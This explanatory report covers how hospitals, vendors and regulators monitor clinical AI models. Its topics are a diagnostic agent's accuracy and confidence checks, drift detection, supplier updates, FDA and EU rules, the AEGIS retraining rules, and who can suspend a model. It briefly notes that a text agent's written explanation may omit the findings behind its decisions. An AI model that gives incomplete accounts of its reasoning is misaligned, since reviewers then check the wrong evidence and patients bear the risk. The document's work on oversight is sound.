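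The team tested it on the records of 546 emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 12 diseases.

| Agent | Correct diagnoses | Median time per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $0.002 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $0.04 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $0.13 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $0.15 |

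Decision2Care's accuracy was within the range of the language-model agents, as Bao and colleagues say, but at the low end. It misdiagnosed about 28 more of the 546 patients than Claude Sonnet 5 did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. More than half of the gap comes from cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. Appendicitis also raised its overall accuracy considerably, because it made up 27% of the admissions and the agent almost always diagnosed it correctly. Its accuracy was about 82% for the other diseases together, and only 46% for pneumonia.

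The agent can choose treatments in the same way. For a patient with appendicitis and a listed allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, it first chose a combination containing a related drug. A built-in allergy check flagged that drug and then a second one, and the agent settled on a third combination. A reviewer can follow these steps in the log. In a separate evaluation, 88% of the agent's drug decisions were judged to follow guidelines, compared with 81% for the care that doctors had documented on the first day. The evaluation covered only patients the agent had diagnosed correctly, so it leaves out treatment for the wrong disease.

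### Following a diagnosis as it changes

One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the agent gave cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) a probability of 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. It gave the correct diagnosis, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), only 0.05. That probability rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest.

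A reviewer can see both the early mistake and the result that corrected it, whereas the curve from most monitoring models doesn't show which finding preceded each change. This case was chosen as an example, but the pattern was common. Across all admissions, the agent ranked the correct disease first in 71% of cases from the history alone and in 93% by the end. After new results, its leading disease changed from wrong to right in 23% of cases and from right to wrong in under 1%.

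The list of likely diseases doesn't determine the agent's actions, though. The team obtains it by asking the decision model a separate question after each step. At the end, the correct disease led the list in 93% of cases, but the agent recorded the correct diagnosis in only 86.5%, so in at least 6.5% of cases it recorded a wrong diagnosis despite a correct list. A reviewer who wants to know why the agent did something has to look at the probabilities for the actions and codes themselves.

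Reviewers can also delete a result and repeat the decision. In 37 patients with pancreatitis, deleting the two enzyme tests that doctors use to diagnose it lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while deleting any other source of information made no difference. Across all diseases, deleting CT reports lowered accuracy by 24 points in the patients who had them, and deleting vital signs or routine blood tests hardly mattered. This method can miss a result that influenced the agent if another result contains the same information. These experiments also repeated only the final diagnosis, so the agent could not order a different test instead.

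According to Bao and colleagues, a text agent is harder to review because its written explanation may omit the findings that led to a decision. This would be serious because a reviewer convinced by an incomplete explanation could check the wrong result. Their evidence is a 2023 paper that is older than all three language models in their comparison, so it can't show how often current models leave out such findings.

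Reviewers don't have to trust the explanation, because they can delete results and rerun a text agent too, though this takes longer. Testing ten results with five runs each, because answers can vary, would take MIRA-v2 about 80 minutes if the runs were done one after another. Decision2Care would need less than two minutes.

### When the agent is confident and wrong

After each case, the team asked Decision2Care for the probability that its diagnosis was right. They set a threshold of 0.70, which about half the cases reached, and treated the rest as needing a clinician's review.

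| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.70 or more | 265 | 4 | 269 |
| Lower confidence | 210 | 67 | 277 |

A clinician who checked the second group would find an error in about one case in four, much more often than in a random sample. Almost half of the 269 confident diagnoses were appendicitis, and all of those were right. Of the other 139, 135 were right, which is still good.

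Staff can get a similar number from a text agent by running it several times and measuring how often its answers agree. Among the 269 cases in which MIRA-v2's five answers agreed most, it made 9, 5 or 3 errors, depending on which language model it used. The best result was slightly better than Decision2Care's but cost many times as much.

In each of Decision2Care's four confident errors, a single imaging report had raised its confidence from below 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.85. In one case, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that diagnosis without ordering the enzyme tests, but the patient had pancreatitis. When the team added an enzyme result from the record, the agent kept its diagnosis but its confidence fell to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician. In two other cases, the patient had cholecystitis, but the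 agent recorded gallstones without inflammation in one and a blocked bile duct in the other. The fourth error is debatable, because the agent recorded bleeding that a scan had found after gallbladder surgery, while the official diagnosis was the cholecystitis that had led to the operation.

Deleting the imaging report corrected three of the four errors. But the team knew the right answers, so it knew which cases to examine. The agent also relied on a single scan for many correct diagnoses, and deleting CT reports made it less accurate overall. A jump in logged confidence after one report looks much the same whether the report helped or misled the agent. A high logged probability doesn't show that the choice was right, and Bao and colleagues have not yet tested whether these probabilities are well calibrated.

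Clinicians' approval doesn't show that the agent's predictions are correct either. Three intensive care clinicians each reviewed 72 cases from another of the agent's tasks, predicting death. The agent ranked patients by risk about as well as they did, although it had read only about half of the records they had. In 91% of the 216 reviews, the clinicians found that it had missed no essential record, and in 84% they called its prediction at least defensible. But the team had deliberately included many failures, and the agent's 90-day prediction was wrong in 33 of the 72 cases. Even if all the unfavourable ratings were for those 33 cases, the clinicians still found the prediction defensible in at least 65 of the 99 reviews of them. Those ratings may have been fair, since in 20 of the 33 cases most of the clinicians were wrong too. A reasonable prediction can turn out to be wrong, so a hospital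 needs data on outcomes as well as reviews.

All of this work used past records, so the agent could see a chest CT only if a doctor had thought to order one. Some of its success is therefore due to those doctors. On a live ward, the available results would depend on the agent's own choices, and a test it failed to suggest might never be done.

The confidence figures could still be useful for live monitoring, because they need no outcome labels. When the team withheld the patients' histories, the share of confident diagnoses fell from 50% to 35%. A hospital could detect that drop with about 70 patients. When the team replaced the decisive results with normal ones, the share fell to 4%, which would be obvious after a handful of patients. As with other methods of detecting data shifts, a change in the mix of patients could cause a false alarm. If appendicitis made up 10% of admissions instead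 of 27%, the share of confident diagnoses would fall to about 40% even though nothing was wrong.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Bao and colleagues also ran Decision2Care with other decision models, which shows how replacing the model might affect accuracy. With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model, overall accuracy was 87.2%, almost the same as before, but that figure doesn't show how accuracy changed by disease. Accuracy in cholecystitis rose from 78% to 88%, or about 13 more patients out of 129. In the other diseases together, the new model must have got about 9 fewer right out of 417, a loss small enough to be chance.

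Replaying stored cases is a good way to catch a supplier's unannounced changes. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products approved, says it suggested in 2024 that makers rerun a fixed test every night for this purpose. With the 546 cases, accuracy typically varied by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between runs of the same agent, so a sudden drop of more than about 2 points would rarely be due to chance. A nightly run would cost about $29,000 a year for MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 and under $500 for Decision2Care. Using 100 cases would cut the cost for MIRA-v2 to about $15 a night, but the test would reliably detect only drops of roughly 3 to 5 points or more.

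A nightly test detects a change only after the new model is in use. If the contract kept the old version available for a few months, the hospital could replay cases and run the new version silently before switching to it.

### What the FDA is asking

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. The FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not even draft guidance and sets no expectations for companies. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

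To monitor performance after approval, the paper says makers could repeat their pre-approval tests and compare the results with preset limits, have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, or watch for drift. The agency also asks whether software could do some of the supervision. The paper would require a language model that grades test answers to be as independent of the maker and the model's developer as a human grader.

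For devices built on an underlying model, the FDA's position is that makers must test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Covington, another law firm, reports that the agency asks how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. The paper also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates, but acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to do so.

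The most far-reaching question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly for this trade, which would also save its clients money. It says that a study before approval tests one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is sound, if incomplete, because no test can cover everything people might type into a chat.

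Monitoring finds many faults only after they have affected patients. Suppose staff need to grade 390 outputs to notice that the share with serious errors has doubled from 2% to 4%. By then, about 8 more of those outputs than expected will contain a serious error, as will many more that nobody sampled. That may be acceptable for a summary that a doctor checks before using it, but it is much harder to accept for an agent that starts treatment on its own.

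The FDA may not make the trade at all. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after approval to fill some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory specialists. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), objects to judging a product's general "competency", as the FDA proposes by analogy with the training of doctors. The Chamber, a business federation that represents device makers and AI developers among others, wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs more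 urgent care. Such tests would also help with monitoring, because staff can count how often a product fails to recognise an emergency more easily than they could track its general competence.

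## Who should watch the model and who can switch it off

Counting missed emergencies protects patients only if someone is responsible for the counting and has the power to act on the result. Hospitals, vendors and regulators could each do this job, but none has everything it requires. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in which laws exist, but it is often unclear who has to monitor a clinical AI system and correct it.

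### What hospitals, vendors and regulators can see

The best argument for having the hospital watch the model is that its staff can examine a patient whose score looks wrong, find out whether that patient deteriorated, and see whether anyone answered the alert. The hospital can also act within minutes, because it controls what appears on its screens.

Most hospitals use some models they did not build. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks. Among those with any predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their records software, 68% had models from other firms, and 55% had developed some themselves. A hospital may be able to tell that a bought model has gone wrong but not find out why. It may also have too few patients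 to tell that anything is wrong. For example, a ward with five events a month needs about six months to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%.

A vendor with 30 such customers could detect the same fall in about six days, if the fault affected all of them and the vendor knew what had happened to their patients. The vendor also knows how the model works and which version each hospital runs, but patient outcomes stay in the hospitals' records. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift while hospitals monitor whether the tool is safe in daily work, and warns that separate data stores may get in the way. Developers would then be tracking drift without the outcomes, which show a loss of accuracy most clearly. Vendors also have a commercial interest in good results. Epic had reported an AUROC of at least 0.76 for the sepsis model that scored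 0.63 in Michigan.

A regulator has no product to sell and can force a vendor to hand over data or correct a fault. But it is far from the patients and often starts with little evidence. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, researchers found evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission for only 3 of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. European regulators may not be able to tell from their own database which products contain AI. In a study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database, reported by the Greek news site Newsbeast, researchers found documented AI functions in 386 products, but for 358 of these they had to look outside the database.

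Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises a principle that could partly settle who is responsible for what. The association, which represents US doctors, wants each party's accountability to depend on its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The association wrote this principle for AI agents and it is not binding, but it suits monitoring models too. By that standard, the vendor would be responsible for updates and for warning its customers, and the hospital for checking outcomes and switching the model off. The regulator would make them share what they find.

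### What hospitals do now

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a survey in which 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas did so less often. The figures in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) work out to 53% for accuracy and 49% for bias. The two sources may have counted different hospitals or years. In both, at least 39% of the hospitals counted had not checked accuracy on local data.

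Even these figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their models, because a hospital that tested a model only once, before switching it on, can truthfully report having checked it. The survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* avoids this problem by covering monitoring after introduction separately. In the paper's analysis, a hospital also gets credit only if its checks cover most or all of its predictive models.

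Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports survey findings on hospitals' use of AI for medical images. Only 31% of the hospitals surveyed monitored it at set intervals with a fixed protocol. Another 34% monitored it from time to time or when a problem arose, and 23% did not monitor it at all. Of the 95 hospitals that did some monitoring, 16% relied on the vendor, 20% did it themselves and 45% combined the two. A hospital that monitors its AI only when a problem arises will miss faults that staff don't notice, such as alerts that have stopped.

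Testing AI tools before they are introduced is more common. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports that 92% of the organisations that had bought AI tools said they had evaluated them. The article covers interviews with only 27 US healthcare leaders, who used "validation" for anything from checking that a tool fits the workflow to measuring its accuracy and drift over time. Fewer than half had a dedicated system for running tests.

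*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil, a doctor who writes about health AI, concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live. That goes too far, because the researchers may not have described what the hospitals did next. The sample is also small. Even if the studies were typical and their reports complete, as many as one in five deployments could have such oversight without any appearing among the 12.

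Some large health systems monitor their models. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes two, using the systems' own figures. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 AI applications, about a third of them developed in-house. A separate team, the assurance lab, tests the riskier ones for accuracy, bias and possible harm, advises on whether to introduce them, and monitors them afterwards. Separating this team from the developers makes sense because developers have reasons to judge their own models favorably.

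Inova, in Virginia, has about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month. It used to track them in spreadsheets and documents, and it couldn't compare the reports it got from different vendors. It now uses a shared platform that it helped a company called Signal 1 develop. At first, staff chose the measures for each tool from scratch. They now start from standard sets, which Inova's chief data and AI officer says cover about 95% of what a tool usually needs.

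Adding tools to Inova's monitoring took roughly six to eight weeks. If each new feature takes that long, about 20 will be waiting to be added at any time, while patients and staff may already be using them. Mount Sinai is testing the same platform but had been doing so for only six weeks. Neither organization has yet shown that central monitoring finds faults sooner, which is what matters for patients.

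### From an alarm to a suspension

An automatic check might find at 2 a.m. that a hospital has sent no deterioration alerts for three hours, when it normally sends more than one an hour. The warning has to reach a person on call, because a shared mailbox might go unread until morning. IHI's *AI Monitoring* reports that some organisations assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. At night, the IT professional is probably the best person to call first, since most of the quick checks are technical.

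It should take minutes to check whether any inputs have stopped arriving, whether anyone changed the software yesterday, and whether the problem affects one ward or all of them. A comparison with outcomes can wait, because it takes weeks and isn't needed to identify a broken feed. Meanwhile, somebody has to tell the nurses in charge that the alerts may not be working.

Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) lists three decisions that a hospital should assign in advance: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back into use. It seems best to give these to different people. Any clinician should be able to override a score for their own patient. Suspension needs one named person on duty at every hour, because a committee can't meet in the middle of the night. The restart can wait until the clinical and technical leads agree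 that they have found the cause. A hospital can use a drill to rehearse these decisions and check whether the person on call knows how to turn the model off.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends that hospitals decide in advance what will trigger recalibration, suspension, new validation or retirement. Without such triggers, staff have to decide under pressure whether a fault is bad enough to act on, and those who championed the model may want to wait for more data.

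How sure the hospital has to be depends on the likely size of the fault and on what replaces the model. If the aim is to catch as many deteriorations as possible, the hospital should switch when the chance of a fault is higher than

P = (g − f) / (g − s)

Here g is the model's sensitivity when it works, s its sensitivity if it has the suspected fault, and f the sensitivity of the fallback. At Yale, eCART caught 76% of deteriorations and NEWS2 caught 65%. With those figures for g and f, the results are:

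| Sensitivity if the fault is real | Switch to NEWS2 if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 0% (no alerts at all) | 14% |

A hospital that suspects a total failure should therefore switch the model off, even if the suspicion is probably a false alarm. If it suspects only a modest loss of sensitivity, it should keep the model on and collect more evidence. The formula leaves out the work caused by false alarms and the confusion of changing systems, so the hospital should require a little more certainty than the formula does before switching.

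Leaving the model on and telling staff to be careful may not keep patients safe. In the chest X-ray study, clinicians followed wrong advice even after a warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls human review insufficient when clinicians can't reliably detect the errors or have no time to look for them, and ward nurses at night are usually in this position.

Afterwards, the hospital needs to be able to reconstruct what happened. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the software version, the relevant inputs and outputs, and how the clinician interpreted them when they affected care. It also advises reporting serious incidents to the manufacturer and the authorities as the rules require.

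### AEGIS and its four decisions

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute, turns some of these choices into fixed rules. It describes a system, intended for manufacturers, that retrains a model whenever new data arrive, then checks whether the new version can go into use and whether the current version is still safe.

For a sepsis model, AEGIS applied these rules to each new version in order, and with one exception the first that fitted decided the matter:

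1. Reject it if its sensitivity is below 65%.
2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 66%, its specificity is below 60%, or its sensitivity is more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the original model.
3. Approve it with conditions if the new data differ moderately from the old.
4. Otherwise approve it.

AEGIS measures the difference in the data with a drift score from 0 to 1. The published values match the share of the model's 34 monitored inputs that changed significantly. A separate alarm covers the current version of the model. It sounded when that version failed on new data with a drift score above 0.90.

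The team tested this on public records of 20,336 intensive care patients. They measured every version's accuracy on the same 4,067 patients, whose records they had kept out of training.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision on new version | Alarm about current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Real patients from hospital A | 72–75% | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Real patients from hospital B | 81% | 0.41 | Approve with conditions | No |
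| 7 | Clean data, but with another hospital's data mixed into the training set | 70.2% | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 69.7% | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean data | 82% | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted inputs and outcomes | 43% | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

The team built rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the table shows that the rules run as designed, but not how well they would catch an unplanned fault. Even so, a hospital that charted only AUROC would have seen little sign of the drop in sensitivity in round 10. Sensitivity fell to 43%, while AUROC was 0.912, hardly lower than the 0.922 at the start.

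Round 8 was the exception, and the decision is harder to defend. The new version's sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points below the original model's 72.3%, so the second rule called for clinical review, but AEGIS approved the new version. Afdideh and colleagues attribute this to the separate alarm, which seems to have let AEGIS postpone comparing the new version with the original model. They argue that danger to the current version strengthens the case for releasing a new one. That makes sense only if the new version performs better on the unusual patients, and a good result on the old test patients can't show that.

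In a separate test that used only real data, the team compared 100 batches of patients from hospital A with 100 from hospital B. With 500 patients per batch, the drift score detected every change of hospital, with no false warnings. With 200 patients, it detected only 11% of the changes. A small intensive care unit might need a year to admit 500 patients. The score also uses only inputs, so it misses concept shift.

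The second application was a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, tested on 2,601 people. AEGIS used simpler rules here and approved five of twelve new versions. It rejected the last five because each did worse on the fixed test scans than the last approved version. Yet four of these scored higher on the newest scans available at the time than any approved version had on the newest scans at its own review. The comparison is rough because those scans came from different patients each time, but it suggests that a fixed test set can block a needed update when a hospital's patients have changed permanently. Under AEGIS, people have to decide when the test set is out of date. The thresholds are also only illustrations, which a manufacturer would have to replace after its own risk analysis.

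### What the law requires

In the United States, a manufacturer can file a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, which issued guidance on these plans in August 2025. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, such as retraining on new data, and the tests each version must pass. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the guidance isn't binding and doesn't specify which measures or thresholds should trigger an update or a return to the old version.

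These plans affect how long a suspension lasts. Most AI devices are "locked" after approval and don't learn from new data, as one of the AEGIS researchers told Newsbeast, so every improvement needs retraining and validation. A vendor with an approved plan might be able to repair a drifting model sooner than one that has to apply first.

Some monitoring models never go through FDA review. US law exempts certain decision-support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA published new guidance on which software qualifies. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) states that the Epic Sepsis Model had no FDA clearance and that only the hospitals oversaw it. The hospital may be the only party that checks such a model.

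RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to set separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. The proposal addresses a real gap, because a hospital that builds its own model is both vendor and customer, and nobody outside has to review the model. But academic centres are among the hospitals best able to check their models, and the proposal would do little for a rural hospital that buys one.

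The European Union's rules go further, at least on paper. Its medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act adds monitoring duties for providers of high-risk AI (Article 72) and for organisations that use it (Article 26). According to Cognizant, these organisations must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, and immediately report serious incidents. Article 26 also requires them to suspend a system when they have reason to think it poses a risk to health or safety, which is the closest thing to a legal answer on who switches a model off.

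Hospitals don't have to comply with the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 26 also requires users to keep automatic logs for at least six months. In a small hospital, though, a ward with five events a month would need 22 months to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, and by then the hospital could lawfully have deleted the logs from when the fault began. A hospital that wants to investigate slow faults should keep its logs for several years.

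In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require device manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring their products and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Drift is probably as unlikely to appear in these reports as in the FDA's.

It is also often unclear who pays when a fault harms a patient. *AI liability*, from Becker's Hospital Review, cites a World Health Organization survey in which fewer than one in ten countries in the organization's European region had liability standards for AI errors. Yesil warns that hospitals could bear the full legal liability for tools they don't monitor. But uncertainty about liability could also discourage monitoring, because a hospital that looks for faults creates a record of what it knew.

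### The cost for a small hospital

The strongest objection to making hospitals responsible is that many can't afford the monitoring. In TechTarget's interviews, 11 of 27 leaders named shortages of money, time or skilled staff as a main obstacle to their AI plans, more than named any other problem. IHI also says that no ready-made software for continuous monitoring exists yet. If the law required full monitoring everywhere, some small hospitals might give up useful models and go back to scores on paper.

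A common approach is to match the review effort to the risk. Suppose a hospital has 70 AI tools and reviewing one takes a day. Reviewing all of them every month would keep more than three people busy full-time. If the hospital reviews the 10 riskiest monthly, another 20 every three months and the remaining 40 once a year, it needs about 20 working days a month, which is one person's full-time work. This mainly helps hospitals with many AI tools. A small hospital whose only AI tool is a sepsis alert saves no time, because a model that monitors acutely ill patients belongs in the group reviewed monthly.

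A hospital with too few events to find a model's faults alone would benefit from sharing the work. One team could analyse outcomes from 20 hospitals that use the same model, which would give it enough events to find a fault they share. Each hospital would still need simple local checks for its own faults, such as counting alerts and missing inputs, and a person on call who can suspend the model.

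A shared system may be starting in the United States. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety organisation ECRI, said on 18 November 2026 that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part. It has also begun accepting reports of AI problems through its network for reporting device problems, and has received the first ones. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names of hospitals. If only large, well-staffed hospitals join, the results may show little about how the devices perform in the hospitals that most need help.

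Shared monitoring also needs funding. AAAiH (2026), an Australian alliance for AI in healthcare, wants monitoring of AI in routine use to be prioritised and funded immediately, so that new risks are quickly detected and communicated. Vendors could help pay through their contracts, since they would learn about faults in their own products. A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can still insist on notice of every update, access to stored inputs and scores, and the right to switch the model off without a penalty.
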